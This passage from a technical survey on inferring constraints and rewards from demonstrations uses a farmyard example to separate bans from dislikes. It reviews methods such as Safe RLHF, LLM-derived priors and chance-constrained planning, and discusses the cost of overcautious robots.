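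### Comparing with trips nobody made

When new demonstrations are unavailable, a learner can search the old ones for moments when breaking a rule would have earned more reward. The method of Zhang and colleagues does this to obtain examples of forbidden behaviour without anyone having to demonstrate it. It takes short stretches of a demonstration, usually 24 steps, and uses its learned model of how the system moves to simulate 64 random variations of each. If a variation would have earned more reward than the demonstrator did, including the estimated reward still to come, the method treats it as forbidden.

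The reasoning is sound under ideal conditions, where the demonstrator is a perfect optimiser and the learner knows the reward, the dynamics and the best reward still obtainable from every state. If a better variation had broken no constraint, a perfect optimiser would have switched to it and then continued in the best permitted way, so at least one step of the variation must break a constraint. The argument doesn't show which step, and the training rule raises the average constraint value over the whole variation, so it can also mark permitted states as forbidden.

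Zhang and colleagues tested the method in four simulated mazes. They mainly compared it with ICSDICE, an earlier method that also learns from recorded data but needs additional trips that may break the constraints. The average overlap between the inferred and true forbidden areas was 0.71, compared with 0.43 for ICSDICE. When a planner used the learned maps, the simulated vehicle spent an average of 7.5% of its time in forbidden areas instead of 18%. Even with the true map, it spent 2.8% of its time there because it cut corners.

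On five simulated walking robots, violations fell by 35% to 97%. The largest reduction was on a four-legged robot with a speed limit, which went from 87.5 violating steps per thousand to 2.8 while its reward fell by about 10%. Rewards fell on two other robots and rose on the remaining two.

All of these comparisons used a known reward. Such a method makes better use of existing trips, but it doesn't add the variation needed to tell a ban from a dislike. If the learner's reward leaves out w, the short cut appears to be worth 2 more than every detour the driver made, so the method labels it forbidden. If the reward includes a dislike of 6, the short cut no longer looks better than the detours, and the same ten detours give no example of forbidden behaviour.

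### Goods that nobody buys

Economists face the same problem when a shopper never buys a product. The shopper may dislike it or may never have considered it. Abaluck and Adams-Prassl (2021), in *What do Consumers Consider Before They Choose?*, use price changes to tell these explanations apart. Economists use the term "consideration set" for the options a person chooses among. Either inattention or a ban can leave an option out of this set, as with the choice sets that Freedman and colleagues studied.

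The method relies on a symmetry in how prices affect sales. If people compare every product and their income doesn't affect the comparison, a small rise in the price of product A increases sales of B by as much as the same rise in the price of B increases sales of A. Inattention can break this symmetry. For example, some customers stay with a default insurance plan unless it becomes bad enough to make them look around. Raising its price by $100 prompts some of them to compare plans, but if every rival cuts its price by $100 instead, the customers who aren't looking don't notice.

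The size of the asymmetry shows how attention responds. Let a be the share of customers who are awake, which depends only on the default's price p₀. Let s₀ and sⱼ be the market shares of the default and of rival j, and let pⱼ be the rival's price. Sleeping customers all keep the default, so sⱼ is a times the rival's share among awake customers. The responses of awake customers are symmetric and cancel, leaving

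(∂sⱼ/∂p₀ − ∂s₀/∂pⱼ) / sⱼ = ∂ ln a / ∂p₀.

For example, suppose a rival gains 3% of the market when the default's price rises by $10, but takes only 1% of the market from the default when it cuts its own price by $10. If the rival's share is 20%, the default's price rise increased the number of awake customers by about a tenth.

Abaluck and Adams-Prassl tested the approach in a laboratory, where participants chose from known subsets of ten goods. Using only the choices, the method accurately recovered how often each good had been available and what the participants preferred. This is direct evidence that people's responses to prices can reveal which options they didn't have, at least when the model of availability is right.

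They then studied prescription drug insurance in Medicare, the US health programme for older people, where more than 90% of members keep the same plan from year to year. Moving members to a cheaper plan by default can help them if they stay because they aren't paying attention, but it does nothing if they stay because changing plans is troublesome, since they will switch back. The estimates showed a great deal of inattention. Moving everyone to cheaper plans brought negligible benefits on average, because adjusting to a new plan is burdensome, but moving only those who would save at least $300 brought large benefits.

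The symmetry test is less useful for a fixed ban. Bhattacharya and Martin (2026) point out in *Unobserved Consideration and Consumer Welfare* that responses remain symmetric if the consideration set is limited but doesn't change with prices. A farmer's ban stays the same however long the detour becomes, so symmetric responses don't rule one out. The paper also shows that symmetry can fail even when people consider every option, if income affects how they value the options, so an asymmetry doesn't prove that options are missing.

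A large subsidy works better because it can make a product the best choice for almost everyone who considers it. The share of people who buy the product then roughly equals the share who consider it. In the farmyard, the equivalent is offering drivers increasing payments to cross. If 60% eventually accept and the rest refuse at any price, the remaining 40% are either forbidden to cross or have never thought of it.

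This conclusion requires that enough money can outweigh any dislike. Bhattacharya and Martin prove that choices explained by any fixed consideration set can also be explained by people considering every option but valuing some too little ever to choose them. More money makes those options somewhat better, but never as good as the others. A driver who would not cross the grass for any sum therefore behaves exactly like a driver who is banned from crossing it, at every price and every income.

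They also show that some decisions don't require knowing whether drivers avoid a route because of a ban or a dislike. Suppose the council puts a toll on the long route and wants to know how much compensation drivers would need. As long as the toll doesn't change which routes drivers consider, the council can calculate the full distribution of compensation from how many drivers choose each route at different prices and incomes. It needs to separate bans from dislikes only for decisions that change which routes are open, such as asking the farmer to lift the ban.

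## Using human judgements and prior knowledge

Offering a driver money to cross the grass can't show whether the driver must not cross or just would never do it for any sum. Asking a question can, but how much the answer reveals depends on the wording.

### What each question measures

Suppose that after ten detours in the two-route yard, the learner can ask one of three questions:

- **"Which route do you prefer?"** A driver who takes everything into account, including the rules, answers the way they drive. They name the long route with probability 1 under a ban and 1 / (1 + exp(2 − w)) without one.
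- **"Was crossing allowed?"** Someone who is right nine times in ten says no with probability 0.9 if there is a ban and 0.1 if there isn't, whatever the value of w.
- **"Which route would you prefer if both were allowed?"** The driver names the long route with probability 1 / (1 + exp(2 − w)), whether or not there is a ban.

The table shows how each answer changes the joint posterior.

| Question | Answer | Probability of a ban | Mean of w |
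|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | | 0.78 | 3.5 |
| Which do you prefer? | Long route | 0.79 | 3.5 |
| | Short route | 0 | 4.6 |
| Was crossing allowed? | No | 0.97 | 3.1 |
| | Yes | 0.28 | 4.8 |
| Which if both were allowed? | Long route | 0.70 | 4.6 |
| | Short route | 0.97 | 1.2 |

An answer to the first question has the same likelihood as a trip, so "long route" provides exactly the same evidence as observing one more detour. The likelihood of an answer to the third question depends only on w, but "short route" still raises the probability of a ban as much as a direct "no" does, because a driver who would like to cross but has made ten detours is almost certainly not allowed to.

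The permission question still has the highest expected information gain about the ban, at 0.38 bits, compared with 0.08 for the conditional question and 0.02 for another detour. If w can be any even number up to 100, a hundred detours alone barely change the probability of a ban, but ten detours and one "no" to the permission question bring it to 0.91.

A driver may misread the first question as asking only about taste. The answer "short route" then means the same as it does for the third question, and the probability of a ban is 0.97 instead of 0. If the learner assigns equal probability to both readings, the probability of a ban is 0.94. Adding "if both were allowed" removes the ambiguity.

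The learner should also account for errors in people's answers. If it treats "yes, it was allowed" as certain, it sets the probability of a ban to zero, although 28% of the yards where it gets that answer have a ban. If it allows for errors and a second person says no, the probability returns to 0.78, provided the two people make mistakes independently. If two people misread the same faded sign, their answers count as only one piece of evidence.

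Some people also say "not allowed" when they mean "I wouldn't". If half the drivers with w = 6 answer this way when there is no ban, a "no" raises the probability of a ban to 0.89 rather than 0.97. It is better to ask the farmer about the rule and the driver about the preference.

When the reward is known, the agent only needs to ask about the constraint. *Interactively Learning Preference Constraints in Linear Bandits* (Lindner, Tschiatschek and colleagues, 2022) presents a way to choose these questions automatically. In a driving simulation, constraints learned this way worked better in new scenarios than preferences written into the reward. In *Querying to Find a Safe Policy under Uncertain Safety Constraints*, by Zhang, Durfee and Singh, the agent asks whether a side effect is safe only when it has no plan whose side effects it already knows to be safe.

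### Ranking demonstrations when the reward is known

The method of Papadimitriou and Brown learns from people who sort demonstrations into groups, such as good, bad and very bad. The reward in state s is

r(s) = (w_N + z ∘ w_P) · φ(s),

where φ(s) lists the features, w_N holds the known nominal weights and w_P the unknown penalties. Each entry of z is 1 if that feature is constrained and 0 if not, and ∘ multiplies the two lists entry by entry.

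If trip i is in a better group than trip j, the model gives that ranking the probability

exp(β r̄ᵢ − m) / (exp(β r̄ᵢ − m) + exp(β r̄ⱼ)),

where r̄ is a trip's average reward per step. With m = 0 this is the Bradley–Terry model, which is a Boltzmann choice between two options. Bradley–Terry records which trip is better but not by how much. The margin m handicaps the better trip, so the learned rewards have to lie further apart to explain the ranking. The user says how the gaps between groups compare, and the method keeps the margins that reproduce those proportions.

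In the main test, a simulated point travelled to a goal past two regions with penalties of 10 and 100. Sorting 180 demonstrations into three equal groups (good, bad and very bad) produced 10,800 comparisons. Without margins, the method's estimates were close to both penalties. They improved considerably when the method also used margins, which set the gap between bad and very bad at about four times the gap between good and bad.

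Papadimitriou and Brown then placed an invisible boundary in front of two simulated running robots. Their method estimated its position with squared errors of 0.07 and 0.20. The method of *Learning Soft Constraints From Constrained Expert Demonstrations* put the boundary near the starting point, with squared errors of 70 and 103, and took about six times as long. But Papadimitriou and Brown's method was given 100 trips labelled as bad, while the other was given 200 supposedly good trips, some of which crossed the boundary but weren't labelled as bad.

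All of this requires knowing w_N. The rankings depend only on the total, w_N + z ∘ w_P, so if w_N is unknown, any split between dislike and penalty fits them equally well, as with the penalties of Glazier and colleagues. More rankings or better margins would not fix this. A small error in w_N could also lead the learner to infer a false constraint. In the main test, the point loses 1 for every step before it arrives. If w_N set this loss at 0.5 instead, the learner could make up the difference by marking "has not arrived yet" as a constrained feature.

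Ranking trips by overall quality amounts to asking people which they prefer. Sorting the same trips by whether they broke a rule would give evidence about z that doesn't depend on w_N.

### Comparing trips by safety alone

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference*, Li, Ruan and Geng (2026) use only judgements about safety. The learner is told which trip in each pair is safer and whether each one is acceptable. It knows the reward but has to learn the constraint cost and the limit. It sets the limit to zero and gives a trip with estimated constraint cost Ĉ a probability of 1 / (1 + exp(Ĉ)) of being labelled safe.

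Li and colleagues' main concern is that the budget applies to an average. One collision often leads to more, so a few trips have very high constraint costs. They say a Bradley–Terry model can rank all the trips correctly and still underestimate the costs of the worst ones, which lowers the estimated average and lets the robot exceed the true limit. They add a "dead zone" of width δ, which replaces the estimated cost Ĉ with Ĉ − δ in the probability of an "unsafe" label. Training then pushes the estimated costs of unsafe trips well above the limit.

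The method first learns from 18,000 recorded comparisons and then from 2,000 more while the robot trains. In the second stage, it adjusts δ until the predicted share of unsafe trips matches the labelled share. An extra term in the training objective spreads out the estimated constraint costs, which gives the robot a clearer signal.

The table shows three simulated navigation tasks. Each cell gives the true constraint cost and then the reward.

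| Task and limit | True constraint known | Li and colleagues | Standard Bradley–Terry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a goal, 20 | 20.7, 23.5 | 18.5, 23.4 | 27.0, 24.3 |
| Push a box, 35 | 36.2, 4.8 | 34.9, 3.2 | 41.9, 4.1 |
| Press a button, 40 | 38.3, 9.0 | 37.5, 8.7 | 50.8, 9.0 |

The standard model exceeded all three limits here, while the new method stayed within them but earned a third less reward in the box task. The new method's advantage was smaller on three running tasks. On one of them, the standard model also stayed within the limit and earned more reward. The choice of δ also matters, since a dead zone of 2 instead of 1 made the robot overcautious.

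A simulator produced all the labels for these tasks from the true constraint cost, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that they assume error-free feedback. A wrong "unsafe" label would do more damage with a dead zone, because the label would then push a harmless trip further over the limit.

A Bayesian learner would have to change the dead zone before using it as a likelihood. At Ĉ = 0 and δ = 1, the probabilities of "safe" and "unsafe" are 0.50 and 0.27, which don't add up to one. The margins of Papadimitriou and Brown have the same problem. Both are useful for training, but their probabilities would distort a joint posterior.

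### Separate labels for helpfulness and harm

Developers often train language models on people's comparisons of two replies, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback. When a user asks for something dangerous, a full answer is more helpful but a refusal is safer, so raters who are asked only which reply is better must each decide how to weigh helpfulness against safety.

Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, collect separate judgements of helpfulness and safety. Raters first label each reply safe or unsafe, checking it against 14 categories of harm. They then rank two replies by helpfulness and, separately, by harmlessness. The helpfulness ranking is like asking which reply the rater would prefer if both were allowed, and the safety label is like asking whether a reply was allowed. One model learns a reward from the helpfulness rankings, and another learns a constraint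 cost from the safety labels and harmlessness rankings. Training then maximises the reward while adjusting a multiplier to keep the average constraint cost within a limit.

After three rounds of training, the share of harmful replies to the test prompts fell from 53.08% to 2.45%. Dai and colleagues also tried combining the two learned models with seven fixed weights between 0.01 and 100, but none balanced helpfulness and harmlessness as well as the adjustable multiplier.

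Raters agreed 69.00% of the time on helpfulness and 66.53% on safety, but only 61.65% on the combined question, so the separate questions are clearer, though the answers are still noisy. If two raters err independently and equally often on a two-way choice, 66.53% agreement means that each is wrong about 21% of the time. At that error rate, a "no" to the permission question in the farmyard would raise the probability of a ban to 0.93 rather than 0.97.

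Later work keeps the two kinds of label but uses them differently. *PKU-SafeRLHF* (2024) reports that training on separate preferences gave better results on both helpfulness and harmlessness than training on single ones. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) notes that the original method doesn't guarantee the trained model meets its limit, and adds a constraint that should hold with high probability. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) leaves the language model unchanged and sets the trade-off between reward and constraint cost when the model writes a reply.

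Researchers disagree about the harmlessness ranking. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) objects that ranking two harmless replies forces the model to give one of them a higher constraint cost. In one of its examples, the original kind of model scored a safe reply at 0.80 and classed it as unsafe, while a classifier scored it at 0.05. But when Dai and colleagues used a safety classifier alone, harmlessness improved much less. Labels matter more for inferring C because they show where the limit is, whereas rankings show which way to move from far beyond it.

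#### Evidence from people who answered both ways

*Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback* (Gong, Varakantham and Kumar, 2025) compared separate judgements of task progress and safety with a single overall judgement on two simulated driving tasks. People judged pairs of recorded trips in each of these three ways, in separate sessions. Training on the separate judgements produced safe driving on 87% and 83% of trips in the two tasks, compared with 80% and 73% when training on the overall judgement. Task performance was also better.

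These results only modestly support asking separate questions. With ten trips from each of three training runs, the differences come to two or three trips per task. The first method also had two kinds of feedback instead of one. An adapted version of Safe RLHF also used separate feedback, but 70% and 55% of its trips were safe, which was worse than the method that used the overall judgement. How a method uses the answers evidently matters at least as much as how the questions are worded.

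A second experiment by Gong and colleagues shows why the reward question should include forbidden trips. When they removed every comparison in which the preferred trip was unsafe, the average reward across eight simulated tasks fell from 0.41 to 0.05, and the average constraint cost rose from 0.81 to 1.77, where the limit is 1. Having less data doesn't seem to explain this, since training on 500 unfiltered comparisons produced as much reward as training on 10,000.

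They also tested wrong labels by flipping some of the safety labels on four tasks. With 10% flipped, their method stayed within the limit on all four. With 20% it exceeded the limit on one task, and with 30% on two. However, the method directly learns how to act, without estimating a reward or a constraint, so it can't report how likely a ban is.

Overall preferences from many people can reveal a safety rule they share, even without other data. *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* models each person's reward as a personal part plus a shared penalty for unsafe actions. If the penalty outweighs any personal taste, everyone prefers any safe trajectory to any unsafe one, and the learned reward scores the safe one higher. But the learned reward also reflects the tastes of whoever contributes the most data. In one test, a majority that preferred standing still supplied ten times as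 much data as the rest, and the learned reward was higher for standing still. Adding that reward to a new task as if it were a safety rule would therefore also slow the robot down.

### Rules, physical limits and language models as priors

We can know something about constraints before anyone drives or answers a question. A written rule raises the prior probability of a ban, though not to 1, because the rule may be out of date or may not apply to this van. If the farm's rule sheet makes a ban 95% likely, ten detours raise that to 99%. If the sheet lists other bans but omits the grass, making a ban only 5% likely, ten detours raise that to 16%.

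A physical limit works differently, because it changes which routes the driver could have taken. Suppose the gate to the grass is narrower than the van. Every explanation then predicts the detours with certainty, so the learner has to return to its original beliefs, a 50% chance of a ban and a mean dislike of 3. A learner that didn't know the gate's width would mistake the detours for evidence of a ban or a strong dislike.

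Another option is to assume by default that changes are forbidden. In *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality*, Zhang, Durfee and Singh argue that a safe agent should change only what the user has explicitly permitted. This rule makes an agent act cautiously, but it is a poor prior for inference because a learner that assumes a ban everywhere can explain any detour without inferring that the demonstrator dislikes anything.

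Chen, Dominguez-Kuhne and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic-Metric Bayesian Risk Fields*, take a prior from a pretrained model. They asked ChatGPT to rate the danger of about 60,000 pairs of household objects, such as a cup of water and a laptop. They then filmed a person carrying objects around other objects in seven short videos and learned which distances that person kept. The score for holding two objects at distance d is

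P(a safe distance is below d) × P(the pair is safe),

where the first factor comes from the videos and the second from the language model. Users can add written rules to the language model's instructions, such as keeping liquids away from electronics.

In two scenes with five recorded movements each, the method picked the same safest and riskiest movements as 17 human judges. ChatGPT and Gemini, asked directly, often chose differently, but they saw only two frames of each movement, while the method used twenty. In a separate test, 14 people rated the risk of movements from 16 robot trials. The method's movements got the best rating 134 times out of 224, compared with 62 for movements a person had steered. Since the raters judged only risk, a robot that kept too far away would also have done well.

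The method treats all avoidance as caution. In the videos, someone moved a cup around a penguin as instructed, and the model then marked the penguin as risky for cups. In the terms used here, the method has a prior on the constraint but no unknown reward, so it can't attribute avoidance to habit or instructions.

### When the prior decides the answer

Along a ridge, the prior alone determines how probability divides between the explanations, so a language model's confident prior can produce a confident posterior even when the trips provide almost no evidence. The table shows the probability of a ban after ten detours.

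| Prior probability of a ban | Dislike w up to 6 | Dislike w up to 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| 0.50 | 0.78 | 0.51 |
| 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.95 |

In the last column, the learner returns whatever probability the language model supplied. If the model gives 95% because most farms in its training data protect their grass, but this farmer doesn't care about the grass, observing ten more detours won't correct the estimate.

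A prior of exactly zero or one is worse, because no evidence can change it. Chen and colleagues noticed this problem in their own formula, where a pair of objects with zero prior probability of being safe stays unsafe at any distance. They therefore soften the prior as the objects move apart. With their settings, a prior of zero becomes 0.05 at ten centimetres and 0.39 at one metre. They also warn that the language model's ratings don't necessarily match human judgement.

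Counting the same knowledge twice is harder to spot. A language model may have been trained on the rule sheet that the learner also uses. If each source makes a ban 95% likely and the learner treats them as independent, its prior probability for the ban rises to 99.7% before it sees any demonstrations. Two language models trained on much the same text can cause the same error.

The simplest way to notice a dominant prior is to report separately how much the trips changed the odds. Ten detours multiply the odds of a ban by 3.6 if w is at most 6, but by only 1.06 if w can reach 100. A factor close to 1 means the trips provided almost no evidence about the ban, however high or low the final probability is.

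The learner can also check the source on cases with known answers. If the language model gives a 95% chance of a ban for each of 100 patches of grass, but the farmers confirm that only 70 have one, then 70% is a more reasonable prior for similar patches. When w is at most 6, ten detours raise the probability of a ban to 0.89 with this prior, instead of 0.99 with the 95% prior.

Without such records, a few permission questions can expose a bad prior. With the 95% prior and w at most 6, the learner assigns only a 2% chance that two independent people will both say crossing is allowed. If they do, the probability of a ban falls to 0.46, and there is good reason to doubt the language model's output about the other patches too.

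## Checking the posterior and planning with it

When a learner puts the probability of a ban at 0.78 after ten detours, that number may reflect the trips, the prior, or a sampling chain that got stuck. We should find out which before a robot acts on it. Either a ban or a dislike can explain the same detours, so inferring both requires some checks that inferring only one would not.

### Checks for two entangled unknowns

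The learner should report the two marginals and the mean dislike with and without a ban. In the two-route yard, the mean is 3.0 with a ban and 5.5 without, and the correlation between the ban and the dislike is −0.45. If w can be any even number up to 100, ten detours leave the probability of a ban at 0.51 and the correlation at −0.05. The correlation is weak here because the trips have barely changed the prior, which treated the ban and the dislike as independent, and not because they have separated the two explanations. The correlation is therefore useful only alongside the factor by which the trips changed the odds of a ban, which is 1.06 in this case.

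The probability of a ban depends on how wide the prior on the reward is. If the largest possible dislike rises from 6 to 8, 12 and 20, the probability after ten detours falls from 0.78 to 0.71, 0.63 and 0.58. If the driver then makes one more detour on a morning when crossing would have saved 20, the probability is above 0.999 whether the largest possible dislike is 6 or 12. After that detour, widening the prior matters only when this limit gets close to 20.

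The learner should also check whether the plan changes with the prior, as Chou and colleagues did in their work on uncertainty-aware planning. Their demonstration revealed three sides of a box-shaped obstacle but not the top, and a prior that favoured larger boxes led to more cautious paths than a uniform one. If the plan stays the same under every reasonable prior, there is little need to decide which prior is right.

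A third check is to simulate one driver who has only a rule and another who has only a dislike, then run the inference on both records. The table shows the average probability of a ban over many simulated records.

| Trips in each record | Ban, no dislike (w = 0) | No ban, strong dislike (w = 6) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 at a saving of 2 | 0.78 | 0.65 |
| 100 at a saving of 2 | 0.96 | 0.16 |
| 10 at a saving of 2, then 1 at a saving of 8 | 0.97 | 0.10 |

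The check fails with ten ordinary trips, because the driver with the dislike makes ten detours in a row 83% of the time, and that record is identical to the other driver's. The simulated dislike has to be strong for the check to be informative. A driver with w = 2 makes ten detours in a row only once in 1,024 records, so almost any learner would pass.

A calibration check compares the probabilities a learner assigns to claims with how often those claims are true. In *Confidence Aware Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Subramanian and colleagues ran one on 500 simulated trajectories, half of which broke the constraints. Their method had a smaller calibration error than an earlier variational method on four of five simulated robots and a similar error on the fifth. But the learner knew the demonstrators' reward, so the test could not detect errors caused by assuming the wrong reward.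 In the farmyard example, only 78% of the yards where a learner that assumes w = 0 gives a ban more than 99.9% probability actually have one. A calibration check can detect this error only if some of the simulated drivers dislike grass.

Finally, the learner should check whether the posterior has inferred constraints in places where nobody had a reason to go. Zhang and colleagues argue that a more rewarding variation of an optimal trip must break a constraint. This argument gives no reason to infer a constraint where no variation would have earned more, so the posterior there should stay close to the prior. If it doesn't, the extra probability came from something other than the trips, such as a neural network's extrapolation to states missing from its training data.

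Methods that return a map instead of a posterior need this check even more. Zhang and colleagues scored their maze maps by marking the 15% of positions with the highest constraint values as forbidden. This put several methods on a common scale, but the same threshold would forbid 15% of positions even in an environment with no constraints.

### Why the marginals mislead a planner

Suppose a robot takes over the deliveries and should respect the driver's tastes. In a new task, crossing is worth 5 more than the detour before subtracting the driver's dislike, w. If crossing is allowed, the mean of w is 5.5, so crossing loses about 0.5. If the robot used the marginal mean of 3.5 instead, it would wrongly estimate a gain of about 1.5. The marginal mean is lower because it includes the cases with a ban, where the robot may not cross and the driver's taste makes no difference.

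The error does the most harm after the robot asks for permission. If the farmer says that anyone may cross, a robot that stored only the marginals sets the probability of a ban to zero, leaves its estimate of the dislike at 3.5 and drives over the grass. A robot with the joint posterior also raises that estimate to 5.5 and stays on the track.

The marginal over C is enough when someone else supplies the new reward and only the constraint carries over. For example, the robot's owner may not care about a bumpy ride. Crossing then gains 5 if allowed, and the robot needs only the probability that crossing is forbidden, which is 0.78. The learner must still calculate that probability from the joint posterior, because assuming a value for w would change it.

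When there are several constraints, the planner needs the probability of each combination of them. Suppose the driver has made ten detours around each of two patches of grass, and each patch independently had a 50% prior probability of being banned. Given the detours, each patch has a 27% chance of being open. The chance that a route over both is allowed is 11%, rather than the 7% found by multiplying, because one strong dislike of grass would explain both sets of detours.

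### What each planning rule does on a ridge

A common rule is to choose the most rewarding plan whose probability of breaking a constraint is below a limit, such as 5%. With an even prior on the ban, the robot stays off the grass whether the dislike w can reach 6 or 100, because the posterior probability of a ban is 78% in the first case and 51% in the second, both far above the limit. When the probability is closer to the limit, the prior on the reward can change the plan. Suppose a ban has a prior probability of 3%. If w is at most 6, ten detours raise that probability to 10%, so the robot takes the track. If w can reach 100, they raise it only to 3.2%, and the rule permits crossing the grass.

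Allowing for stronger dislikes therefore makes the robot more willing to risk breaking the ban. Those dislikes will usually keep it on the track if it respects the driver's tastes, but nothing will keep it there if it has a reward of its own.

The farmer either has a ban or doesn't, so a 5% limit allows a 5% chance that a robot crossing daily breaks the rule every morning, not just on 5% of mornings.

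The robot can instead plan for the worst reward and constraint pair that fits the data. If the ridge includes a ban, the robot always stays off the grass, even if the prior probability of a ban was 1%. That makes sense if the grass might hide a cliff. For an ordinary verge, it is too cautious, because the plan depends on the least likely explanation.

For tastes, the result also depends on what "worst" means. Lazzati and Metelli minimise the largest possible shortfall from the best plan. Suppose the farmer has confirmed that crossing is allowed, and the learner assumes the driver always takes a best route, which leaves w = 2, 4 or 6. At a saving of 5, crossing gains 3 if w = 2, gains 1 if w = 4 and loses 1 if w = 6. Never crossing could therefore fall short by 3, and always crossing by 1. The largest possible shortfall is smallest, at 0.75, when the robot crosses on three mornings in four.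 Crossing is this frequent because of w = 2, which has a posterior probability of less than 0.1%. Maximising the lowest possible reward instead keeps the robot on the track, since crossing loses 1 if w = 6.

The robot can also stop and ask, which is worthwhile only if some answer would change its plan. The table gives the average gain per morning from a reliable answer about the ban, compared with always taking the track.

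| Saving from crossing | Robot ignores the driver's tastes | Robot respects them, joint posterior | Robot respects them, marginals only (wrong) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.09 | 0 | 0.32 |
| 8 | 1.75 | 0.55 | 0.97 |
| 20 | 4.36 | 3.16 | 3.59 |

At a saving of 5, a robot that respects the driver's tastes has no reason to ask the farmer, because it would take the track whatever the answer. Asking the driver as well would add little, since knowing both the rule and the exact dislike would be worth only 0.06 a morning.

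A single unreliable answer may not be enough. If the person asked is right nine times in ten, one "yes, it's allowed" still leaves a 28% chance of a ban, well above a 5% limit. A second, independent yes lowers it to 4%.

### Planning when the constraints are uncertain

The uncertainty-aware method of Chou and colleagues limits the probability of a violation. It starts from all the constraints that fit the demonstrations, as described by unknown numbers such as the sides of a box. The planner then works as follows:

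1. It searches for a path together with groups of possible constraints, such that the path is safe under every constraint in each group.
2. It adds up the probabilities of the groups, which may not overlap, and requires the total to reach the chosen level of safety.
3. As the robot moves, its sensors rule out some constraints, and it switches to a new plan if the old one turns out to be unsafe or wasteful.

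The total in step 2 may omit some constraints under which the path is safe, but it never includes one under which the path is unsafe. So the path is at least as safe as required under the learner's beliefs, though it may be longer than necessary.

In one test, a simulated quadrotor carried a load of unknown weight past an obstacle of uncertain size. Only one demonstration was available, and no path could satisfy every possible constraint in the time allowed, so the planner looked for the safest path available. Its first plan was safe under 69% of the possible constraints. The drone averaged 0.54 violations per trip, compared with 1.30 for a planner that tried to satisfy a random sample of constraints and 9.10 for one that avoided only the areas known to be unsafe.

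Chou and colleagues also found that the predicted number of violations closely matched the results of 500,000 simulated trials. Because the trials drew the true constraints from the planner's own beliefs, the match confirms that the planner calculates risk correctly but does not test whether those beliefs are accurate.

In a second test, a robot arm reached round a storage rack after two demonstrations. Its joints turned through a total of 8.19 radians, compared with 18.24 for a similar planner that had neither the demonstrations nor the assumption of box-shaped obstacles. On the way, the arm hit a box missing from its model. No single obstacle was consistent with both the demonstrations and the collision, so the method added a second one and found a way round.

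All of these experiments assume that the learner knows the demonstrator's objective. An appendix extends the equations to unknown objective weights, but Chou and colleagues did not test that version. Replanning also requires the robot to detect when it breaks a constraint. A robot arm can detect contact with a shelf, but a van detects nothing unusual when it drives onto forbidden grass, so a robot has to ask someone about rules of this kind.

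### Choosing a level of confidence

Subramanian and colleagues let the user choose a confidence level, and their method returns a constraint that should be at least as strict as the true one with that probability. For each trajectory, the learner keeps a distribution over how likely the trajectory is to be acceptable, and it plans with a low value from that distribution instead of the average. If the average is 0.90, for example, a learner at 90% confidence might use 0.77 when it has little data and 0.86 when it has ten times as much. More demonstrations loosen the constraint, so if the resulting policy still earns too little reward, the user knows to collect more demonstrations.

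The experiments covered five simulated robots and two highway driving tasks. At 70% confidence, the violation rate fell below 30% on four of the five robots. The exception was a pendulum task on which every method performed poorly. On a walking robot, raising the confidence from 30% to 90% in steps reduced both the violations and the reward.

The confidence level is the probability that the learned constraint is strict enough, not the rate at which the robot violates the true constraint. If the learned constraint is too loose, the robot might break the true one on every trip or on none. Subramanian and colleagues acknowledge that they can't guarantee a policy without violations.

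The method assumes a known reward, and learning the reward and constraints together remains future work. In the farmyard example, this assumption can matter more than the confidence setting. Suppose the prior probability that the grass is banned is 5%. Ten detours raise it to 16% under the joint posterior, so leaving the grass open is strict enough with probability 84%. The grass therefore stays open if the user asks for 80% confidence, but is banned if the user asks for 90%. A learner that assumes w = 0 would ban the grass at any practical setting, because it calculates its confidence as if w were certainly 0.

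The planner in *Gaussian Process Constraint Learning for Scalable Chance-Constrained Motion Planning from Demonstrations* can calculate the exact probability that a whole path is safe under the learned constraint, but it also assumes the demonstrator's objective is known. Zhang and colleagues list uncertainty about the reward as future work.

In *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints*, Papadopoulos and Vouros (2026) have the planner value each step of a trip separately. Many other methods multiply the safety probabilities of all the steps. With 20 steps at 0.9 each, the product is 0.12, so the whole trip looks unsafe and the robot gets little credit for returning to safe ground. Yet a large reward can still outweigh a step that has only a 50% chance of being safe. Papadopoulos and Vouros also discourage the learner from valuing an action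 in an unfamiliar state above what the demonstrator did in the most similar familiar state.

This gives the robot a reason to return to familiar states. But the method also observes the task reward and treats unfamiliar states as suspect, so it can penalise states the demonstrators simply had no reason to visit.

### The price of caution

A robot that treats every avoided place as forbidden will refuse many allowed actions. Of 1,000 yards drawn from the prior, about 140 have no ban but still produce ten detours. In each of these yards, a robot that always takes the track gives up a permitted short cut.

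Whether this matters depends on whose tastes the robot serves. At a saving of 5, the driver would prefer to cross in only about 35 of the 140 yards, by just 1 point in nearly all of them, and would rather take the track in the rest. If the robot's owner doesn't mind grass, the robot loses 5 points every morning in all 140. At a saving of 20, caution loses many points in both cases, because even a driver with w = 6 would want to cross.

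In the quadrotor maze, too, the path that was certain to be safe took about five times as much control effort as the one planned with probabilities. That comparison understates the problem for a learner that is also unsure about the objective, because the obstacles in the maze were real, whereas the robot in the farmyard may be taking a detour to obey a rule that doesn't exist.

A cautious robot also produces no evidence that would correct it. It never crosses, so nobody objects or gives permission, and its records contain only more detours. A second learner that treats those records as an independent driver's demonstrations will become more confident of the ban without any new evidence of the farmer's wishes. The robot's own trips should therefore stay out of the data.
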